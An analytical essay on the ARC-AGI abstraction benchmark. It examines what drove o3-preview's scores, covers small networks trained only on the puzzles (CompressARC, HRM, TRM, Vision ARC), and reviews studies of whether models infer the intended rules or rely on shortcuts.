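The December 2024 charts labelled o3-preview "tuned". According to ARC Prize, OpenAI had disclosed that it trained the model on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 tasks) but had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from ARC data.

Chollet and OpenAI described the training differently. Chollet said the model had been adapted to ARC-AGI through the public training set and that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks. An OpenAI researcher replied that the model was fully general. He wrote that the ARC tasks had been "a tiny fraction of the broader o3 train distribution" and that OpenAI had not tuned the final version further for the puzzles. Altman said at the announcement that ARC-AGI was a target, then started to say that OpenAI had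 done no specific work on it, but the recording is unclear at that point.

These statements can all be true. OpenAI could have mixed 300 puzzles with a huge number of other problems and trained one model on everything. But the puzzles' share of the training data is weak evidence of their effect, which also depends on how they were used. 300 puzzles would hardly matter if the model only read them as text. In reinforcement learning, however, the model may have attempted each one many times, with a perfect automatic check on every answer grid. The 75% figure hints at reinforcement learning, because a developer who trains on 300 of the 400 tasks can use the rest to measure progress. OpenAI has not confirmed either version.

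Training o3-preview on the tasks was legitimate, since Chollet published the training set for this purpose. The 2024 contestants trained on far more ARC-like material, in some cases hundreds of thousands of synthetic tasks. But this training makes o3-preview hard to compare with models such as GPT-4o and R1, which had no known training of this kind when ARC Prize tested them.

The training tasks could have taught o3-preview how the grids are laid out as text, which kinds of rules are common and how to check a guess against the demonstration pairs. They probably did not teach it the rules it needed for the evaluation tasks, since those require new ones. Small models needed this practice, as Akyürek and colleagues found with Llama. Large models don't start from zero, as Claude and R1 show, so o3-preview probably benefited less.

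There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the semi-private puzzles, although they had passed through its servers when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and o1. The puzzles arrived without their test answers, and o3-preview did worse on them than on the public evaluation tasks, the opposite of what one would expect if it had been trained on them.

### The released o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model named o3, and ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private puzzles. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, far below o3-preview's 75.7%. The medium score is slightly too low because the model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised the score to 60%.

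At high effort, the model often timed out. It answered 37 puzzles, 82% of them correctly, but ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard. The answers that came back first were the most accurate, and the missing puzzles tended to be ones that models with less compute also failed, so 82% is much too high an estimate for the full set. Counting the missing puzzles as wrong gives about 30%, which is below the low-effort score and just as uninformative. By June, ARC Prize had listed a usable high-effort score of 60.8%, at 50 cents per puzzle.

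OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 used less compute per answer than o3-preview, accepted images as well as text, and had extra tuning for chat and other products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, OpenAI also said that the model was smaller overall and had not been trained directly on any ARC data, including the public training set. ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely, because the public tasks are widely available online.

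(ARC Prize's April article describes o3-preview's training data as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and The Decoder repeats this. Taken literally, it would mean 750 tasks, which would have to include many of the evaluation tasks. The December disclosure and the OpenAI researcher both specified the public training set, so 300 is almost certainly the right number.)

The released o3's score gives a rough upper limit on how much the ARC data contributed. It scored 60.8% without direct training on the puzzles, about 15 points below o3-preview's low-compute run. If the smaller model, the reduced compute and the product tuning each lowered the score or had no effect, the 300 tasks account for at most about 15 of the 70 points that separate o3-preview from GPT-4o. This limit is uncertain because each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and four more months of development may have improved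 the released model enough to offset part of a larger loss from not training on the tasks.

The released o3 also gives the best evidence that further reasoning training mattered. At high effort, o1 had scored 35% at $1.31 per puzzle. The released o3 scored 26 points more for less than half the money, with no direct ARC training. OpenAI wrote that it had increased both the training compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning per answer by another order of magnitude, and that o3 outperformed o1 in ChatGPT even at equal cost and response time. If so, more reasoning per answer can't be the whole explanation, though a better base model could still be part of it.

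This also fits OpenAI's account of o3-preview. The released o3 beat every 2024 solver except o3-preview on the semi-private set at 50 cents per task, which would hardly pay for a search through thousands of branches. The December runs may still have used a judge, but this result makes one less necessary to explain their scores.

### What changed in each comparison

| Comparison | Scores | What changed |
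|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1, high effort | 5% to 35% | Reasoning training; longer answers; possibly the base model |
| R1-Zero to R1 | 14% to 15.8% | Human-labelled chains; about half as many tokens |
| o1, high effort, to o3-preview, 6 samples | 35% to 75.7% | More reinforcement learning; 300 ARC tasks; longer chains; more samples; possibly the base model |
| o3-preview, 6 samples, to released o3, medium effort | 75.7% to 53% | Smaller model; no direct ARC training; less compute; image input; product tuning |
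| o1 to released o3, both at high effort | 35% to 60.8% | More reinforcement learning; different amount of reasoning; possibly the base model |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Berman's solver | 14% to 53.6% | Up to 500 programs per puzzle; a check on the demonstration pairs; new prompts |

Each of these pairs differs in more than one respect. Most people had the third row in mind when they asked why o3-preview scored so well, but it is among the least informative because every candidate cause changed at once. A clean test of the ARC data's effect would compare two copies of o3-preview, one trained with the 300 tasks and one without, using the same number of samples for each.

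Some comparisons between runs of the same model isolate the effect of compute. OpenAI's o1 gained 14.5 points from low to high effort, the released o3 gained 12 from low to medium, and o3-preview gained 11.8 from 1,018 additional samples per puzzle. No similar comparison exists for reasoning training or ARC data.

### How far compute alone could go

The o1 scores allow a rough estimate of how much of o3-preview's lead came from compute. Between low and high effort, o1 gained about 8.8 points for each doubling of its tokens. Between medium and high effort, it gained only about 5.3. The low-compute run of o3-preview used 335,000 tokens per puzzle across its six samples, compared with 22,000 for o1 at high effort, which is 3.9 doublings. If o1 had continued to improve at either rate, it would have reached

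> 35 + 3.9 × 5.3 ≈ 56%
>
> 35 + 3.9 × 8.8 ≈ 69%

On this estimate, compute accounts for between half and five-sixths of the 41-point gap between the two models. The estimate is on the high side because it treats six separate chains as equivalent to one chain six times as long. o3-preview gained only about 1.6 points per doubling from extra samples, though it had fewer puzzles left to solve. If only the length of a single chain counts, o3-preview's 56,000 tokens are 1.3 doublings more than o1's 22,000. At that length, o1 would have scored between 42% and 47%, and compute's share of the gap could be as low as a sixth. The estimate can't be narrowed much further because it relies on three o1 scores, each uncertain by 4 or 5 points.

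Compute can also raise scores substantially without reasoning training. ARC Prize reported that Berman's program search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 14% to 53.6% without changing the model's weights, a larger gain than o1 made over GPT-4o. Chollet took the o3 result to mean that architecture is everything and that no amount of compute would have produced it with GPT-4. The search results suggest a weaker claim, that a system needs an effective way to use compute. Berman's solver used a Python check, and o3-preview used the reasoning it had learned in training.

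In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell suggested calling the 2024 results "the bitter lesson of ARC". She was alluding to an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods using large amounts of data and computation outperform attempts to build human knowledge into a system. Chollet had wanted a test that rewarded solvers for needing little data or computation.

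More compute doesn't always help. In June 2025 ARC Prize listed o3-pro, OpenAI's more expensive version of o3, at 59.3% for $4.16 per puzzle. The ordinary o3 had scored 60.8% for an eighth of that price. In the April test, o3 used more tokens at high effort than at medium effort to reach the same answers, and its wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. The model probably both writes more and fails more often when a puzzle is hard, so this pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes.

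### What the same score cost later

Later models reached o3-preview's level for far less money:

| Model | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| Released o3, high effort | June 2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | By March 2026 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | By March 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Inkling | July 2026 | 79.5% | $0.30 |

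The $27 figure is based on o3-pro's price. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had beaten o3-preview's low-compute score at about 1/160 of that cost. Inkling, an open-weight model, cost about 1/90 as much as o3-preview. The 87.5% run cost far too much to appear on ARC Prize's leaderboard, which shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

Dropping from six samples to one would cut the cost at most sixfold. The remaining factor of about 26 for Gemini 3 Flash must come from cheaper tokens, shorter chains or both. Some ARC-AGI puzzles need very little reasoning. ARC Prize (2025) describes one on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

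The fall in cost shows that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require the huge amount of sampling used in December 2024. Later developers replaced whatever that sampling contributed to o3-preview's score with other methods, mostly applied before the model saw the puzzle. Better reasoning training is an obvious candidate. Training on ARC data is another, because ARC Prize came to believe during 2025 that public ARC material was helping commercial models, although it could not tell how much the material helped or whether the companies had trained on it deliberately.

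## Small networks trained only on the puzzles, 2025–2026

Every solver that passed 50% in 2024 was built on a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so comparing these solvers can't show how many puzzles a system could solve without that background. In 2025 several researchers started networks from random weights and trained them only on ARC-style grids. The largest network in their main results had a few tens of millions of parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Their scores show roughly how well a network can do when trained on the puzzles alone, though the designers also built in a good deal of knowledge about grids.

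### CompressARC: a new network for every puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025) took this furthest in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains only on that puzzle's grids for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes, before giving an answer.

The method relies on the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description of it. In task 0ca9ddb6, which has red and blue cells, you could describe the output grids by listing every cell, but it is shorter to list the inputs and state once that red cells get yellow corners and blue cells get orange sides. If the description also had to include the test output but could fill that grid with anything, following the rule would add no length, whereas any other content would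 have to be spelled out as an exception. The shortest description should therefore contain the right answer.

Searching through all possible programs for the shortest one would take far too long. Liao and Gu fix the form of the program instead and leave only its numbers open:

1. The program draws a set of random numbers, called z.
2. A neural network turns z into probabilities for the colour of every cell in every grid of the puzzle, including the missing test output.
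3. The program picks a colour for each cell according to those probabilities.

To print this particular puzzle, the program has to store two seeds, numbers that fix how a random draw comes out. One seed steers the draw of z and the other steers the choice of colours. A seed can be short if the draw needs little steering, so the second is short when the network already gives the correct colours a high probability. Training adjusts the network and the distribution of z to reduce the expected length of both seeds:

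> L = KL(N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1)) − the sum of log p(correct colour) over all known cells

The first term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of z, fitted to the puzzle with mean μ and variance σ², is from a standard normal distribution. This is how much information about the puzzle z carries. The second term measures how much information is needed to correct the network's colours. Neither term includes the missing output, so the network fills it in using what it learned by compressing the other grids.

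CompressARC never writes the program, because finding the seeds would take too long. The loss also leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, which a real program would have to store and which would take up far more space than a handful of grids. The method is therefore based on description length but does not minimise it exactly.

Liao and Gu built much of CompressARC's knowledge into the design of its network. Rotating, flipping or recolouring a puzzle changes the network's computations in the same way, so it treats all colours alike unless z distinguishes them. Its layers contain handmade operations, such as shifting a grid by one cell or carrying the largest value so far along a row. Liao and Gu did not train the network on the public training tasks, but they used those tasks to improve these operations. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has almost no experience and fairly rich priors.

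CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks and 34.75% of the training tasks. For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on the demonstration pairs of one puzzle at a time, and it solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks, or three of the 400. Training an ordinary network on a single puzzle therefore achieves very little. CompressARC differed from the U-Net in both its loss and its design, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

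Liao and Gu followed the training on one puzzle in detail. Light-blue lines divide its grid into nine boxes. The corner boxes stay black, the middle one turns magenta, and each of the other four takes a colour that depends on which side it is on. After 50 steps the network drew the lines in the right places. By step 200 it was drawing patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and by step 350 it had the right colour on each side. At the end, nearly all the information in z was in four of its 18 parts. These held information that included the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. The researchers call this a lucky run, because in some repeats one of the four parts lost its information and CompressARC then typically got the answer wrong.

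### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network from the Singapore AI company Sapient. They reported a score of 41% on the public evaluation set and attributed it to a brain-inspired design in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out the details. The paper attracted millions of views on social media, and ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model itself. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which ARC Prize published that August, reports scores of 32% on the semi-private set, at $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

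HRM receives a single input grid with a code that identifies the puzzle, and produces the output grid. It never sees a puzzle's demonstration pairs together. Each code has an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts, so what the model learns about a puzzle's rule is stored partly in the embedding and partly in the shared weights. At test time, it receives the test input with the same code.

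This only works if HRM has trained on the puzzles it will be tested on. It trained on the demonstration pairs of 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks. ARC Prize does not regard this as a leak, since the model is never given the test outputs. Every solver is supposed to study the demonstration pairs, and the test-time training of 2024 also used them to change a model's weights. But HRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose code was not in its training data, so its 41% score does not measure how the finished network would do on a new puzzle.

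ARC Prize then changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Change | Effect on the public evaluation score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | At most about 5 points lower |
| Training with one round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Training with up to eight passes instead of one | Twice as high |
| Training on the evaluation tasks only | 31% instead of 41% |
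| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost none |
| 30 altered copies instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

A transformer, the standard network design behind language models, performed nearly as well as HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computing, which may explain part of the remaining gap. HRM's brain-inspired design therefore contributed little.

Refinement mattered much more. After each pass, HRM feeds its result back into itself to improve it, up to 16 times. Most of the benefit came from doing this during training, rather than from having more passes on each puzzle at test time. A model trained with up to 16 passes but given only one at test time scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one pass.

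The 31% run is the best evidence of what produced HRM's score. Without the training tasks and ConceptARC, the model kept three-quarters of its score, and ARC Prize concluded that HRM is essentially test-time training without pretraining, like CompressARC. The run does not show how well HRM would do if trained on each puzzle separately, because the network was trained on all 400 evaluation tasks together, and learning from one could have helped it solve others. ARC Prize did not have time to train on each task separately, but guessed that the score would be close to CompressARC's.

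### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM and got a better score. The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, replaces the two modules with a single network of two layers and 7 million parameters. It works with three sets of numbers. The first, x, represents the input grid and the puzzle's embedding, y is the current answer, and z is a kind of scratchpad. One cycle of the model goes like this:

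> six times: z ← f(x, y, z)
>
> then once: y ← f(y, z)

The same network f does both jobs. It distinguishes them by the presence of x, which is included only when f updates the scratchpad. TRM runs three of these cycles, reads a grid off y, and compares it with the correct output. Training adjusts the weights using only the third cycle, and the first two give that cycle a better starting point. This procedure repeats up to 16 times, each time starting from the previous y and z, so a puzzle can go through the network 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 times.

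On the public evaluation sets, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A network of 27 million parameters that predicted the output directly, without a loop, scored 21% and 0%. On Sudoku, TRM did worse with four layers than with two, even with about the same amount of computing. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit such small data sets, but offers no theory of why recursion helps.

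Like HRM, TRM trains on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks, together with the training tasks and ConceptARC. Training took about three days on four Nvidia H100 processors. TRM's final answer is the most common one across 1,000 altered versions of the puzzle. The TRM paper emphasizes that the model beats most language models with less than 0.01% of their parameters. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 15.8%. But R1 answered with frozen weights, while TRM had trained for days on data that included the evaluation puzzles' demonstration pairs.

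The figure of 7 million parameters is also too low because it leaves out TRM's embeddings, one for each altered version of each puzzle. Counting them brings the total to more than 300 million, according to *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, a post by the developer of a rival model.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined the copy of TRM that ARC Prize uses to verify its scores. The model solved 40% of the public evaluation tasks with the vote and 29.25% with a single prediction. It solved none when given a blank code or another puzzle's code. This follows from the design, since the model's only information besides the code is the input grid, which rarely reveals the rule on its own. The loop again added little at test time. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first step and never rose above 40.5%.

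Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the embedding may select a small program for each puzzle, which the shared network then runs. If the network had become a general interpreter, it should be able to handle a new puzzle once it had a suitable embedding. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, tested this by taking a TRM trained on ARC-AGI-1 and training only new embeddings for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It scored close to zero. The model did better when the network's weights were trained too, and a version trained this way within the 2025 contest's computing limits scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. The earlier training helped the network learn new puzzles, but it could solve almost none of them without further changes to its weights.

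### A vision model and a 67-cent transformer

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the puzzles as pictures. Their model, Vision ARC, is an 18-million-parameter transformer of the type used for photographs. It places each grid at a random position and scale on a larger canvas and divides the canvas into small patches, so that it learns patterns that don't depend on a shape's position or size. These measures and a two-dimensional coding of positions raised the score from about 27% to 54.5%. A gain this large fits earlier evidence from Xu and from Bober-Irizar that many failures on these puzzles came from misreading the grid.

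Vision ARC keeps the evaluation tasks apart more strictly than HRM and TRM do. It first trains only on the 400 public training tasks, with 1,000 extra examples of each from RE-ARC. Then, for each evaluation puzzle, it trains on that puzzle's demonstration pairs for about 70 seconds, answers, and resets to its first-stage weights. It scored about 10 points lower when it adapted to all the evaluation puzzles at once, possibly because so much further training made it forget what it had learned in the first stage. Without the first stage, it scored 26.4%.

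Vision ARC combined with a U-Net reached 60.4%, about the same as the average crowd worker's 60.2%. A U-Net of 17 million parameters alone scored 47.5% in this set-up. Liao and Gu's U-Net had solved three of 400 puzzles, so a standard image network can do quite well when it is given the canvas, altered copies of the puzzle and training on other puzzles.

In 2026 an ordinary transformer scored about the same as TRM after an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes the model, which trains from scratch on the training and evaluation tasks together, with the test outputs hidden. The 67 cents covers both training and answering. An earlier version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% for $2. Its developer thought the key was probably that it learned to predict the input grids as well as the outputs. That explanation did not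 hold up, because the new version predicts only the outputs and does at least as well.

Removing either of two other features lowered the score to 24%. One is the position encoding, which overlays the output grid on the input grid so that matching cells line up. The other is the embedding shared by all the pairs of a puzzle. A score of 24% without the embedding is surprisingly high, because the model processes only one pair at a time and so has only the test input to work from. It presumably recognised many puzzles by their appearance.

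The developer argues that ARC Prize was too quick to credit refinement loops, since this model matches TRM without one. A model evidently doesn't need a loop to score in the forties, although ARC Prize's tests still show that HRM depended on one.

Critics called the method "training on test". The developer correctly replied that the phrase refers to training on the test outputs, which the model never sees. A stronger objection is that the model trained on all 400 evaluation puzzles at once, when a solver can't normally expect hundreds of new problems to arrive together. The developer agreed that this objection had some merit and trained the model on each task without the other puzzles, which lowered the score to 20%.

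*ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, by N8Programs, reports that another small transformer, with 50 million parameters, scored 9% on the public evaluation set before its weights adapted to the puzzles and 47.75% after. The higher score also benefits from a second guess and a choice among 128 candidate answers, so the weight updates account for only part of the rise.

### A solver with no neural network

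Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, removed the network as well. Their 2026 solver, AlexNot, shares CompressARC's idea of solving a puzzle by compressing it, but it searches for actual programs that a person can read. It improves them by evolutionary search, guided by handwritten pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge. It has no weights to train on the demonstration pairs and uses them to evaluate its programs.

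AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation tasks (13.33%), using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. It scored higher than every small network described here, though it beat the Vision ARC ensemble, which scored 11.1%, by less than three puzzles. ARC-AGI-2's designers had removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, so AlexNot did more than repeat Wind's 2020 success. Like Wind's solver, though, it gets much of its skill from what people wrote into it. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural solver that had won the 2025 contest, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

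AlexNot used handwritten knowledge and a short search, and scored as high as the small networks or higher on ARC-AGI-2. This makes it harder to credit the networks' scores on that benchmark to anything special about neural learning.

### How much of ARC-AGI-1 fitting can explain

The next table compares the networks' scores on the public evaluation sets. The CompressARC figure for ARC-AGI-2 comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

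| Solver | ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle alone | ARC-AGI-1, with other puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | Not used | 4% |
| HRM | Not tested | 41% | 5% |
| TRM | Not tested | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Vision ARC, single model | 26.4% | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| 67-cent transformer | 20% | 44% | 7% |

Three very different networks solved between 20% and 26% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when trained only on the puzzle being solved, so this training, with suitable assumptions about grids, seems to be enough for a fifth to a quarter of the set. Adding training on other puzzles roughly doubles that share. For Vision ARC, those other puzzles all came from the public training tasks, so a score above 50% does not require training on the evaluation puzzles together.

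These networks weren't pretrained, so they can't have learned the published answers that way. Their developers could still have tuned the designs to the public set by trying many versions and keeping the best. HRM scored 9 points lower on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. ARC Prize considered this drop larger than usual but too small to suggest serious overfitting.

A score of about 40% is also weak evidence that a system has learned to abstract, because Wind's hand-written solver had scored 39% on the same public tasks.

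The best small systems still fell well short of o3-preview. On the public evaluation set, o3-preview scored 82.8% with six samples, 22 points more than the Vision ARC ensemble, a difference of about 90 puzzles. On the semi-private set, it scored 75.7% and HRM scored 32%. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, o3-preview did this without changing its weights for each puzzle. Language and general knowledge are unnecessary for about half of ARC-AGI-1. They may well have helped o3-preview with the rest, but so may its reasoning training and far greater computing power, which the small networks also lacked.

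## Whether the solvers found the intended rules

ARC-AGI-1 gives the same credit for a correct grid however the solver arrived at it. A high score is therefore good evidence of fluid abstraction, the ability to infer a new rule from a few examples, only if three further things hold:

1. The puzzles were new to the solver.
2. A solver can get the grids right only by finding the intended rule.
3. The solver found the rule with little experience and little effort.

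All three come in degrees, and the evidence against them is of very different strength.

### Were the puzzles new?

o3-preview solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles, which were unpublished at the time. They could still have been similar in kind to the 300 public puzzles OpenAI had trained the model on.

Chollet and colleagues think this sort of familiarity now inflates scores, though they cannot say by how much. If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones and a developer has trained a model on plenty of public material, the model needs to adapt only slightly to do well.

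In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 relied on the digits that stand for colours, which shouldn't affect the solution. They replaced the ten digits with other symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0, and the model's average score on the public evaluation tasks over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. They conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted such models to the digits. The drop may also have occurred because ordinary text contains far more grids of digits than grids of punctuation. GPT-4's score had changed a good deal with the format too, when Xu and colleagues tried colour words in 2023. GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its score, so most of its success didn't depend on the usual digits.

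Newly written puzzles are a more direct test. *PotARCin* introduces P-ARC, a set of 50 handmade puzzles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved between 84% and 89% of the public training tasks on the first attempt, but only 45%, 64% and 31% of P-ARC. The designers judge the new puzzles to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, though they ran no formal human trial, so difficulty could explain much of the drop. It less easily explains why models with similar scores on the public tasks finished up to 33 points apart on P-ARC. Claude used roughly twice as many tokens as the others on P-ARC, which must explain part of that gap. Still, the puzzles the models did solve are hard to attribute to memory, because the set had not been published.

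### The rules that models state

Melanie Mitchell wanted to know whether o3-preview used the abstractions that the puzzles are meant to test. OpenAI never released that model, so her group at the Santa Fe Institute tested the released o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 instead.

They used ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in the same format that are meant to be easy for people. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. There are ten puzzles per concept and three test inputs per puzzle, for a total of 480 tests. GPT-4 had got 25% of them right, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

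Beger and colleagues asked each model for two things, the output grid and the rule in plain words. They ran the tests once with the grids as digits and once as pictures, with and without access to Python. For comparison they had the grids and rules of people who had solved the puzzles as pictures in an earlier trial. These are the shares of correct grids on the first attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort:

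| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

(The 2023 comparison gives 91% for people in the same trial, presumably because it counts later attempts as well.)

On text, o3 did slightly better than the average person. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstration pairs but misses that idea, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the pairs. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer only because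 of which numbers happen to stand for the colours, so a person looking at the coloured picture could not have thought of it.

Of the correct grids, this many came with each kind of rule (the models' figures are for text with Python):

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
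| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids were based on an unintended or wrong rule, against about 7% of people's. The human figure is a minimum, because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. The human share rises to 9% if those cases are left out, and would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, if people had used an unintended or wrong rule in all of them. That is very unlikely, but the true gap is probably somewhat smaller than about 20 percentage points.

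The table can also be used to compute a stricter score, which counts a test only if the solver gave both the right grid and the intended rule. On this score, o3 gets 55% and people get between 54% and 68%, depending on what we assume about the unclear rules. o3 is no longer clearly ahead of the average person, but it isn't far behind either. The study shows that the number of correct grids overstates how often o3 abstracts. It doesn't show that o3 doesn't abstract, as is sometimes claimed.

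A stated rule may not reveal how the model solved the puzzle. The researchers found that o3's rule matched its grid in 98% of cases on text, but their check would not detect a model that arrived at a grid some other way and then described it accurately.

One can also fairly object to calling an unintended rule a shortcut, since the demonstrations permit it and it is reasonable for a solver that receives digits to look for patterns in them. People might do the same if they got the puzzles as text, though Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested this. They dispute the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, and their argument holds as long as unintended rules exist and often work.

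The study's figures imply that o3's grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Nearly half of the shortcuts therefore fail on the test input, and a solver that used only shortcuts would score somewhere in the fifties on ConceptARC. If ARC-AGI-1 is at all similar, o3-preview can't have reached 75.7% or 87.5% that way. The claim that only the intended rule will do is false, but a very high score does require the intended rule, or something equivalent to it, on most of the puzzles.

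Some shortcuts would pass many more tests. In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that fills the smallest share of the box around it. This works on all the puzzle's test inputs because the other shapes cover up the bottom one, but it would fail on a stack whose bottom shape was mostly visible.

### The right rule and the wrong grid

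A model can also understand a puzzle and still get no credit. Beger and colleagues found that when o3 was shown the puzzles as pictures and could use Python, it stated the intended rule in 40.0% of the tests but produced the right grid in only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models got the grid's dimensions wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colours. About half of o3's answers to picture puzzles contained such a visual error.

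It happens on text too, mostly to Claude. The researchers ran the three models three times on 48 of the tests, without Python, and these were the averages:

| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.1% | 59.0% |

o3 scores 13 points higher than Claude on correct grids, but the two models find the intended rules equally often. The gap comes from how reliably each model writes out a grid and how often a shortcut gives it the correct answer, neither of which has much to do with abstraction.

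Mikel Bober-Irizar had made a similar argument just after the o3 announcement, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. He had found that larger grids lower models' scores but hardly affect people's. He blamed the text format, which can put neighbouring cells 60 tokens apart, and the length of the answers, which can reach about 1,800 tokens. In earlier work with LLaMA and GPT-4, letting the models try each puzzle by columns as well as by rows had raised their scores by up to a factor of two. At a conference, he had heard giving these puzzles to a language model compared to asking a person to reason in four dimensions. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) points out that presentation also affects how hard people find a puzzle.

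The ConceptARC results partly fit this account. o3 scored 80% on counting puzzles, where the answer is usually tiny, such as a short bar, and people scored 61%. On clean-up puzzles, which require the solver to copy a whole grid without its stray cells, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. But writing out the grid can't have been the only difficulty, because clean-up also had one of the highest shares of unintended rules. In one case o3 recoloured each cell to match the majority of its neighbours, a rule that doesn't involve identifying an object and removing the stray cells from it.

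That example shows why perception and reasoning are hard to separate. Chollet built the puzzles on a set of priors that includes objects. If a solver sees cells where people see a square, one can describe the failure as poor perception or as the lack of an abstraction the test is meant to measure. Bober-Irizar leaves open whether the fault lies with the benchmark or the models.

### Newer models

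The models in the rule study were a year or more old by the end of 2026. Mitchell's group tested a newer set with *PotARCin*, which replaces the hand-sorting of rules with automatic checks. For each of the 400 public training tasks, a model has to use the rule in five ways, each in a fresh session:

- write a Python program that carries it out;
- judge whether each of five further pairs follows it;
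- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work back from an output grid to a possible input.

Testing the program comes closest to repeating the 2025 study, because the program has to give the right output on about 300 further examples of the puzzle, which a shortcut would rarely do.

| Model | Correct grid | Correct program | All five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 58.2% |
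| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 38.6% |

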